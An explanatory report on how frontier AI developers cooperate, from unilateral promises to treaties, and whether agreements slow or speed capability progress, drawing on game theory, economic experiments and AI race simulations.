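# Informal cooperation among AI developers, and whether formal agreements speed up AI progress

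## What informal and formal cooperation mean, and what it means to speed up progress

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (also called SpaceXAI), and several Chinese companies are close behind. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

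These companies compete for customers, researchers and chips, but they also cooperate, in ways that range from a promise on a company website to a joint text signed by the president. Since September 2026, several of their leaders have said publicly that AI development should slow down. This report asks which kinds of cooperation developers can begin before any law or treaty compels them, and whether those arrangements last. It also asks whether a formal agreement about AI can speed up progress, even when its signatories intend to slow it down.

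Cooperation is informal when no court, regulator or treaty body can enforce it. A formal agreement is a binding contract, a statute or a treaty, with stated duties and a way to enforce them.

### How developers build a frontier model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. A training run sets these numbers automatically, using thousands of chips to process data and adjust the weights over weeks or months. Pretraining is the first large stage of a training run. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The research organisation METR runs a well-known evaluation that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human.

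Compute is the computing power used in training. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so a company that triples its chips and doubles its efficiency has six times as much effective compute. An agreement that caps chips still allows algorithmic efficiency to grow.

Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems. In its full form, no human takes part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for the full form, a system that designs and develops its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used the term more loosely for AI's growing part in building the next generation, and wrote that in this sense it had already started across the industry. The two statements are compatible because they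 use the term differently. Anthropic expects that in the full form, the pace of development would depend entirely on compute and gains in efficiency.

### Why competitors can end up less careful than any of them wants

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes an imaginary company with an image-recognition model that is ready to sell but not properly tested. Suppose a rival has a similar model, and both need three more months of testing. If both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other and both sell a safer product. But if only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so both launch at once. They split the market much as they would have if both had waited, but with worse products.

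This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each expects to gain more by not cooperating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the idea to AI companies. In the paper, a company cooperates if it keeps its spending on safe development at an acceptable level and defects if it lets that spending fall. Cooperating companies can still compete over everything else. The paper also names five conditions, including trust, that make cooperation more likely.

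The argument assumes that arriving first is an advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may be false. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they do better. But the argument doesn't require a final winner. It is enough that whoever is ahead at the moment has a moderate advantage and that several companies are close together. Companies also don't cut corners on safety in every industry that rewards speed. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market pressure are the most likely reasons they don't race to the bottom.

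Some collective action problems benefit the public. Companies in a price war would all prefer higher prices, but customers benefit from lower prices when the companies cannot agree to raise them. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, so cooperation among AI developers is not automatically good.

People inside the companies describe their position in much the same terms. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an international framework to slow development, and signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This testimony fits the theory but does not prove it, because a company that says it cannot stop also has commercial reasons not to. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement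 on safety*, point out that in theory the leading AI companies could slow down at any time.

### Forms of cooperation, from loosest to tightest

| Form | What it is | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral promise | One developer announces what it will or will not do, whatever its rivals do. | The developer acts otherwise, or waters the promise down without saying so. |
| Matching public promises | Several developers separately announce the same promise, each expecting the others to keep theirs. | One developer drops its promise while the others still keep theirs. |
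| Information sharing | Developers tell each other about attacks, failures, dangerous capabilities or safety methods. | A developer holds back something that it agreed to report, or exploits what it received for commercial gain. |
| Joint testing | Developers give each other access to their models and run evaluations on them. | A developer refuses the access, or hands over a different model from the one it uses or sells. |
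| Shared outside evaluator | Several developers let the same independent body inspect their models and practices. | A developer shuts the evaluator out of relevant work or suppresses its findings. |
| Voluntary accord | Developers sign one text with stated commitments and no legal force. | A signatory misses a commitment, and pays at most in reputation. |
| Binding contract | Companies sign terms that a court will enforce between them. | A party breaches the terms, and the others can sue. |
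| Statute | A legislature imposes duties on every developer in its jurisdiction, including those that never agreed. | A developer violates the duty, and the state can penalise it. |
| Treaty | States accept duties towards each other and undertake to control the companies on their territory. | A state violates the terms, or lets one of its companies do so. |

The line between arrangements that are legally binding and those that aren't falls between the contract and the voluntary accord. The rows are ordered by how hard an arrangement is to leave, which differs from how much it changes what companies do. A single company's promise, checked by an on-site inspector, may constrain that company more than a vaguely worded treaty would.

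Defining a breach is easier than detecting one. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders had never seen the original date, so they couldn't tell whether the delay happened. The critic does believe that something was delayed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In this case, a law written for another purpose made an informal promise a little more credible.

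Verification means checking that another party is doing what it promised. Amodei prefers to do this with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic first committed to this practice alone. Other developers could make matching promises, or they could all share an evaluator by admitting the same organisation. The practice can thus move from one row of the table to another without being redesigned.

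Companies can make matching promises very quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on a Saturday in September 2026. It was much less clear what each company had committed to do, and vague promises are harder to break than specific ones.

Voluntary accords are usually more specific. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined the following year (White House, 2024). The accord of September 2026, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits six companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. In December the signatories added deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord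 on Thursday* (2026), the internal team and external auditor are due by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. If the companies publish what they have done, anyone can recognise a missed deadline as a breach. But the companies only "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January, so a company that tries and fails to do this has not broken the commitment.

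Accords can also turn into law. According to the 2026 text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Some American states have already passed laws, and Quartz reports that Amodei cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates. Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement on missiles, as a case in which states managed to check on each other, but adds that such regimes took decades to build and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

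### Agreements to restrain and agreements to develop together

An agreement to restrain development limits what its parties do, for example by capping the size of training runs, requiring certain tests before release, or imposing a wait. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing or release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours pacing and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His outline for legislation includes "speed limits" on using AI to build AI. According to Ya Libnan, one of these is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next.

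Developers who agree to develop AI together pool researchers, chips or results. OpenAI's 2019 post recommended a mild version, joint research on problems that all developers share, such as formal verification of AI systems (mathematical proof that a system has a given property). In a stronger version, rivals would train a model together.

Whether an agreement speeds up progress has to be judged separately for restraint agreements and joint projects. The parties to a restraint agreement want to slow progress, so any acceleration is a side effect, and anyone who predicts it has to explain what would cause it. The parties to a joint project often want to speed progress up, but they may not succeed. Askell and colleagues note that patent races help innovation but make companies duplicate each other's work. A joint project avoids this duplication but may lose the motivation that comes from competition.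 The success of a research consortium is therefore no evidence that a pause would backfire, nor can we judge consortia by a treaty that its signatories evaded.

Real agreements can mix the two. The 2026 accord sets no limit on speed and restrains companies only by giving them extra work during training and deployment. It also commits them to regular meetings on safety standards and best practices. Joint safety research is harder to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

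### What "speeds up progress" means

Capability progress is the rate at which the best AI systems become able to do more. An agreement speeds it up if the best systems gain abilities sooner than they would have without the agreement. For example, if the ability is completing a task that takes a skilled person a month, the agreement speeds up progress towards it when some developer gets there earlier than any developer would have otherwise.

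Comparing the years before and after an agreement does not show whether the agreement sped up progress, because the pace can change for other reasons. Anthropic reports that the length of task that AI models can reliably complete now doubles roughly every four months, where it used to double every seven. If developers had signed an agreement just as that trend steepened, anyone relying on a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed the faster pace to the agreement.

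An estimate of an agreement's effect on speed also needs to state what would happen without the agreement, which might be an unrestrained race or informal cooperation that would have slowed the companies a little anyway. A statute that only writes down what developers already do has almost no effect on speed, however strict it looks. The comparison also has to cover every developer, including those that don't sign. Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone changes who the front-runner is and accomplishes much less than a joint pause. Another company may then build the world's best system nearly on schedule.

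An agreement's effect on the pace of progress can also change over time. Before it starts, developers who expect a limit may rush to finish training runs, or stop investing in work they think it will forbid. While it is in force, it may slow the signatories or speed up the work they have pooled. After it ends, the signatories may return to their old pace, or move faster because they accumulated chips and ideas in the meantime.

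Some arithmetic shows how much the last possibility matters. Suppose that capability, by some measure, doubles every four months without an agreement. Over two years that makes six doublings, a factor of 64. Now suppose a perfect one-year pause at the start:

- If growth then resumes at the old pace, the second year brings three doublings, and the factor is 8.
- If it resumes with a doubling every three months, it catches up with the path without a pause only three years after the pause ends.
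- If it resumes with a doubling every two months, it catches up at the end of the second year. Should that pace continue, the agreement will have sped progress up from then on, although everyone kept to it for a full year.

These rates are invented, and no industry-wide pause has occurred from which to measure real ones. But the example illustrates why saying that an agreement "slowed AI" or "accelerated AI" means little without a date.

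Speeding up the frontier is also different from speeding up the spread of existing abilities. Anthropic expects major changes even if model capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, as businesses and governments adopt what already exists. An agreement could speed up that adoption while leaving the frontier unchanged or even slowing it. OpenAI's 2019 post gives the example of airlines, which benefit commercially when governments oversee safety and investigate incidents in detail. This oversight leads more people to fly without making aeroplanes faster.

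## What game theory says about cooperation without enforcement

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show when a company would keep an unenforceable promise purely out of self-interest. Askell and colleagues analyse two companies that each choose whether to cooperate on safety or defect. Each company has four possible payoffs, which game theorists usually label with letters:

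- R, if both companies cooperate
- T, if it defects while the other cooperates (T stands for temptation)
- S, if it cooperates while the other defects
- P, if both defect

Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then the better choice if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Each of Askell and colleagues' five factors helps this condition hold by changing one of its five quantities. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's summary of the paper.

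| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety and publicly commit to a high standard. |
| Shared upside | R rises | Fraud and risk specialists from rival companies attend the same events because they all learn to manage risk better. |
| Low exposure | S rises | A manufacturer that switches to lead-free solder loses little if a rival doesn't, because the rival can't sell in the EU. |
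| Low advantage | T falls | A company that departs from the USB standard ends up with a connector that doesn't fit most devices. |
| Shared downside | P falls | After the Three Mile Island accident, which hurt the whole industry, nuclear companies set up and funded their own inspection body. |

A company may defect even if it trusts its rival completely. Suppose its payoff is 5 if it defects while its rival cooperates (T), 3 if both cooperate (R), 1 if both defect (P) and 0 if it cooperates while its rival defects (S). The company then does better by defecting whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But if T drops to 2, perhaps because customers avoid companies that skimp on testing, cooperation becomes the better choice once the probability that the rival cooperates (p) exceeds one half. If S also rises to 0.5, p only has to exceed one third.

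Askell and colleagues recommend that companies correct false beliefs about the risks and about how far their interests conflict, work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to outside scrutiny, and support incentives for meeting high safety standards. Scrutiny mainly raises trust. Incentives lower T, but they have to be large enough to make defecting worse than cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if praise and reproach lowered a defector's payoff by 1, it would still get 4, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

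### Why meeting again makes cooperation easier

The companies in this example choose only once, while real developers choose again with every model. Askell and colleagues warn that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that interact repeatedly can build trust and retaliate.

Suppose both companies cooperate until one of them notices that the other has defected, and that both then defect forever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let k be the number of months before anyone notices a defection, and let d be the weight a company gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. A company that always cooperates earns R every month. One that defects earns T for k months and P in every month after that. If we add up the payoffs with their weights, cooperation holds when

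R ≥ (1 − d^k)T + d^k P, which is the same as d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If T is 11 it is 8/10, or 0.8. The lowest values of d at which cooperation holds are then:

| Months before anyone notices | T = 5 | T = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Cooperation therefore requires less patience when detection is faster and more when the temptation to defect is bigger. This is the theoretical case for monitoring arrangements such as embedded evaluators, which could shorten k. S is no longer in the condition, so once both companies are cooperating, a company's exposure doesn't affect whether either gains by stopping, though it does affect whether a company dares to start.

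Ordinary business impatience does little to discourage cooperation here. A company that discounts the future by 10 percent a year has a monthly d of about 0.992. At T = 5, it would keep cooperating even if a defection took seven years to detect, and at T = 11, even if detection took two years.

The bigger threat is that punishment stops working. Suppose that, with probability w, the defector is so far ahead by the time anyone notices that it keeps earning 5 forever. With the original payoffs, the condition for cooperation becomes d^k ≥ 0.5/(1 − w). If w is one quarter, d^k has to be at least 0.67. If w is one half, it has to be 1, which is impossible for any company that discounts the future at all. So cooperation can fail even among very patient companies if the winner of the race gains a decisive lead. Monitoring also lowers w, because a defector caught early has had less time to pull ahead.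 Askell and colleagues similarly note that if AI progress is very rapid, development starts to resemble a one-off game, even if no single system is a sudden leap.

### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

If both companies know that the game ends in December, neither has a reason to cooperate in December, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Both will therefore defect in December whatever happens in November, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter anyone in November either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

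An uncertain end breaks this chain, because there is always some chance of another round. For example, the AI race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) lasts at least five rounds and then has a one in five chance of ending after each. Once those five rounds are over, a player who values all rounds equally has a d of 0.8. With the payoffs above, cooperation would survive if defections took three rounds to detect (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) but not if they took four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

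Nobody knows when the AI race will end, or whether it will. Askell and colleagues think it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would favour cooperation. But companies' incentives to cooperate depend on what they believe about the race, and a developer that expects its next model to settle it has the incentives of a player in the last round.

Companies may not cooperate even when cooperation could hold, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. In an equilibrium, neither company can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Two patient companies that can watch each other closely may still race because each expects the other to.

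### More rivals, and better-informed ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-time race with a single winner. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A team's enmity measures how much it minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

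The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous here. Adding teams does too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. In that case, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

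Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities adds danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome. When capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how close the second team is and cuts safety until the second team has no reason to undercut it. At enmity 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 settles on a safety level of 0.3, so disaster follows 70 percent of the time. This is a concern for developers that are only a few months apart and publish test scores with every release.

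Armstrong and colleagues' result also seems to contradict the repeated game, in which information makes cooperation possible. Stafford and Trager (2022) explain the difference in a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with a slight edge is certain to win everything, so a team that knows its rivals' capabilities knows exactly what it must do to beat them. But for now, nobody knows what steps lead to transformative AI. The teams in Armstrong's model also choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish anyone. This objection seems right to me only for some kinds of information. A company that learns a rival has cut its testing can respond, but a company that learns it is one month behind may just be tempted to hurry.

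### Agreements that enforce themselves

Stafford and Trager model two states, one ahead of the other in AI, but the logic also applies to companies. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money, sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. A state that reaches some unknown level of knowledge develops transformative AI and gains a lasting advantage. Stafford and Trager consider a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to acting without a deal, which usually means racing.

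Whether the deal holds depends on how far the leader is ahead of the laggard. In one numerical example, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. High stakes can help the deal hold. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader has less to fear from a race, and the deal fails whatever the gap.

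A leader can sometimes keep a laggard from racing by sharing technology when cash payments would fail. A laggard that takes cash and does no research falls further behind, until it poses no threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing before then, so the leader plans to stop paying even earlier, and the deal unravels back to the start, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to carry out its threat to race. The sharing deal can hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful.

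The leading American developers are probably too evenly matched for this bargain, because each would have to give up a race it might win.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread without anyone having to work out the best one. In their model, developers can choose whether to commit to acting safely, and those who break a commitment face sanctions. When the race for supremacy was short, these commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario the researchers considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions.

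The sanctions are essential in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A pledge without them doesn't change the payoffs, so a player still gets 5 instead of 3 by betraying a partner who keeps its word. A sanction worth more than 2 removes that gain. Stafford and Trager criticise an earlier model by Han's group for assuming that natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. Selection does seem a poor description of an industry with a handful of leading companies, which may have only a few generations of models to learn from each other's failures.

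### Models from 2026

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-maximising companies would slow down without government intervention. Each company chooses its speed of development, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate of its own. Once the leading company's capability outruns safety, both companies face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. The result depends on how high that risk is:

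- If it is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Faster safety progress and greater patience also favour pacing. In the intermediate case, both companies prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a company with a small lead ends up with about 1.5 percent less if it slows down against a rival that always races than if it races too. The threat to race forever after a breach is credible in this range, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

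Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide new models until release. At intermediate risk, pacing now holds only if the delay is short enough, as in the repeated game above. At high risk, it can hold however long the delay is. But joint racing is now also an equilibrium at every level of risk.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines trust between companies that each suspect the other might never stop racing, whatever the danger. When trust is high, the probability that two rational companies race forever falls roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. If those odds are ten times better, an endless race is about a hundred times less likely.

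Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, during the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the developers race. Under a common rule, it would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the incentive to win so that racing developers would take 18 months.

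If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule. Gan also finds that the White House accord would not slow the race, because audits don't reduce what each developer gains from speed. Even if every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. Complete openness would do better, because if all developers published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. But Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

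Gan's conclusions differ from Fudenberg and Koh's partly because they set up their models differently. Gan's developers each choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't retaliate when a rival speeds up, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can change speed at any moment. Real developers can respond to each other, but probably not instantly, because they need time to find out what a rival is doing and to redirect a training run.

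Breaches are easier to spot when there are few developers. But according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the cost of arranging and checking each deal keeps direct cooperation rare. In that model, pooling data and designs also speeds up development, which raises the expected damage unless a fee makes developers bear the cost of that damage.

### How real companies differ from the players

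All these models treat a company as a single actor with one set of aims. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit in order to examine a bad case, but they find the assumption implausible and warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. Employees and investors may care how the technology affects the world. Staff who object to a broken promise can resign or speak out, which lowers the gain from defecting and helps others find out sooner. Investors could encourage either cooperation or defection. A company that is about to raise money may care far more about the next few months than its long-term interests would suggest.

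Defection is also less clear-cut in practice than in the models. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can invest in safety to different degrees, and can defect without meaning to if they don't foresee the consequences of their neglect. A vague agreement makes it even harder to tell who has broken it. This is a serious problem for a grim trigger, which ends cooperation forever after one apparent defection. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each month, cooperation lasts only 20 months on average, even if nobody cheats. More forgiving rules let cooperation survive mistakes, but they also punish cheaters less.

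Nobody knows the payoffs, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether companies pace or race depends on the risk of disaster, and real developers disagree about that risk. A company that thinks the risk is low may see no reason to slow down, even if a more worried rival would slow down with it. Better evidence about the risk could therefore make cooperation possible without changing the risk itself.

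The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right game. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers developers who want to keep their future AI systems from coming into conflict. They all prefer any agreement to none, but each prefers a different one, like two friends who want to go to a concert together but disagree about which. Reaching an agreement is difficult, but once they have one, nobody gains by leaving, so it needs no monitoring. Developers who all want a slowdown could face the same problem if the leader wants to start now and the others want to catch up first. Repeated meetings can make an agreement harder to reach, because a company may refuse several acceptable deals in the hope that its rivals will give in.

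## What laboratory games, simulations and expert surveys show

In many repeated games, cooperating and racing are both equilibria, so theory alone can't predict which one companies will reach. Experiments show what people do in a similar position. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas.

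### Repeated games with real players

In most of these experiments, two people played a match of unknown length. After each round, each player saw what the other had done, and the match continued with a fixed probability that both knew. When a match ended, they began a new one. The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round of a match, for payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

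| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the chance of another round, as the theory predicts, but beginners hardly respond to it. AI developers are arguably beginners. Their executives have dealt with the same rivals and suppliers for years, but none has been through a race to transformative AI, and there may be only one. Their first moves may therefore depend less on incentives than the theory predicts.

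Even experienced players often fail to cooperate in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. By the seventh match, 49 percent of people opened by cooperating in these games, compared with 14 percent in games where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the evidence contradicts economists' common assumption that players will settle on the best equilibrium available.

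Part of the explanation is that players don't know what their partners will do, so they cooperate less when S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, is low. Suppose the payoff is 5 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 3 for mutual cooperation (R) and 1 for mutual defection (P), and the chance of another round is 75 percent. Suppose also that a player expects the partner either to defect always or to use a grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round. The player should cooperate if the chance of a grim trigger is at least 20 percent when S is 0, or at least 50 percent when S is −3. Cooperation was common only in games where players needed very little confidence that their partners would cooperate.

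Many people still defected in some of those games. One experiment gave 36 players a 95 percent chance of another round but a large temptation to defect, equivalent to a T of about 8 and an S of about −3. By the same calculation, a 10 percent chance of a cooperative partner was enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but 40 percent of the players defected in the first round of the seventh match.

These results support Askell and colleagues' advice to reduce exposure. They also suggest that developers should start with small steps, such as a short delay or the exchange of one kind of test result, because a developer that takes a small step alone loses little.

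Experiments also partly confirm that a known last round undermines cooperation. People who know how many rounds they will play often cooperate early and stop near the end, although the theory predicts they will defect from the start. One of the pooled papers found more cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending than in games of the same average length with a known ending. But another experiment, in which people contributed to a shared fund, found no such difference in total contributions.

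These percentages don't transfer to AI companies. The players had one partner and two options, and they learned of every defection immediately, which is better verification than any developer has now. If four in ten people still defect under those conditions, good monitoring alone probably won't guarantee cooperation.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested a game with a shared catastrophe, which a prisoner's dilemma lacks. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost a large sum, usually €15.

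In some groups, the students knew they needed 150 chips. In others, they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had paid. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether students knew the exact loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges and knew they weren't binding.

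| Threshold | Loss | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average pledge per person | Average contribution per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 8 of 10 | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips |
| Known | Uncertain | 10 of 10 | 14.4 chips | 15.6 chips |
| Uncertain | Known | 0 of 10 | 15.8 chips | 7.7 chips |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0 of 10 | 15.5 chips | 8.0 chips |

The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine students buy 15 each, the tenth can prevent the catastrophe by spending €6 and loses €15 by refusing, so keeping the promise is in that student's own interest. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the 5 cents that every chip pays. An expensive chip costs €1, which is more than the buyer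 gains but less than the €2 the whole group gains, so the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference in this experiment, but knowing where the danger began helped people cooperate. This narrows the game theory's point that better evidence about the risk could make cooperation possible. AI developers don't know where the danger begins. They can agree on a limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, but a company that suspects the real danger lies well beyond the limit has little reason of its own to respect it.

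Students also kept their unenforceable pledges far more often when they knew the threshold. With a known threshold, 98 percent contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and both failures came from a single person who broke a pledge. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, 82 percent contributed less than they had pledged. The rules for communicating were the same, but students who knew the threshold used their pledges to coordinate, while the others pledged high amounts to encourage other people to contribute. Public promises by AI companies could serve either purpose, and nobody can tell which from the wording. The students made only one set of pledges, so the experiment can't show whether people keep believing promises after seeing some broken.

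Cooperation can succeed even when the threshold isn't known exactly. In a follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertainty. Their theory predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain width and fail above it, and behaviour did change sharply around that point. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarises several such experiments, people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

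The AI industry has fewer leading companies than these groups had members, which should help. With ten players, the loss would have to reach €95 each before an expensive chip paid for itself within the uncertain range. With five players and a threshold between 50 and 100, each chip counts for twice as much, so a loss of €47.50 would be enough. But companies with different leads, costs and beliefs about the danger would also have to agree on who gives up what. The students didn't face that problem because they all had the same accounts.

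### Role-playing the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise simulating an AI race between the United States, China and large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, divided into two governments and two companies. Each turn, every team chose two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others had chosen. Teams could keep their actions secret. If a team deployed "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game, a dice roll usually decided whether it was safe.

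The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and AI companies arranged four of the games for their own groups. Five others took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

Few games produced an agreement to slow development or build the most advanced AI jointly. Cooperation usually came from governments, after they had nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it. American companies sometimes cooperated more loosely and voluntarily, by working together on safety research. But companies also told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves, then hurried to add safety work near the end.

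When the teams signed an agreement, the facilitator could privately ask each of them whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defected. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. In the games with the best prospects, teams recognized the problem early, built trust over several years of game time, and eventually agreed to treaties with strict verification.

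The game can't confirm the finding about verification, because the designers wrote it into the rules. The facilitator made defection easier or harder depending on how much effort the teams had put into verification. The designers also arranged the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it can't confirm that pattern either.

In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator offered it the option of waiting. No team delayed because of safety concerns, even though many players knew about the dangers. This fits the theory of the last round, since players know that a session has to end. They also lose nothing when their imaginary world is destroyed, and may want to see what happens. Real executives would lose far more in a disaster, but they would also gain far more by winning.

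In the game Intelligence Rising, companies almost always raced when all research was public. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness better than it fits Gan's finding that openness would slow developers down, though publishing research in the game is not quite what Gan proposes.

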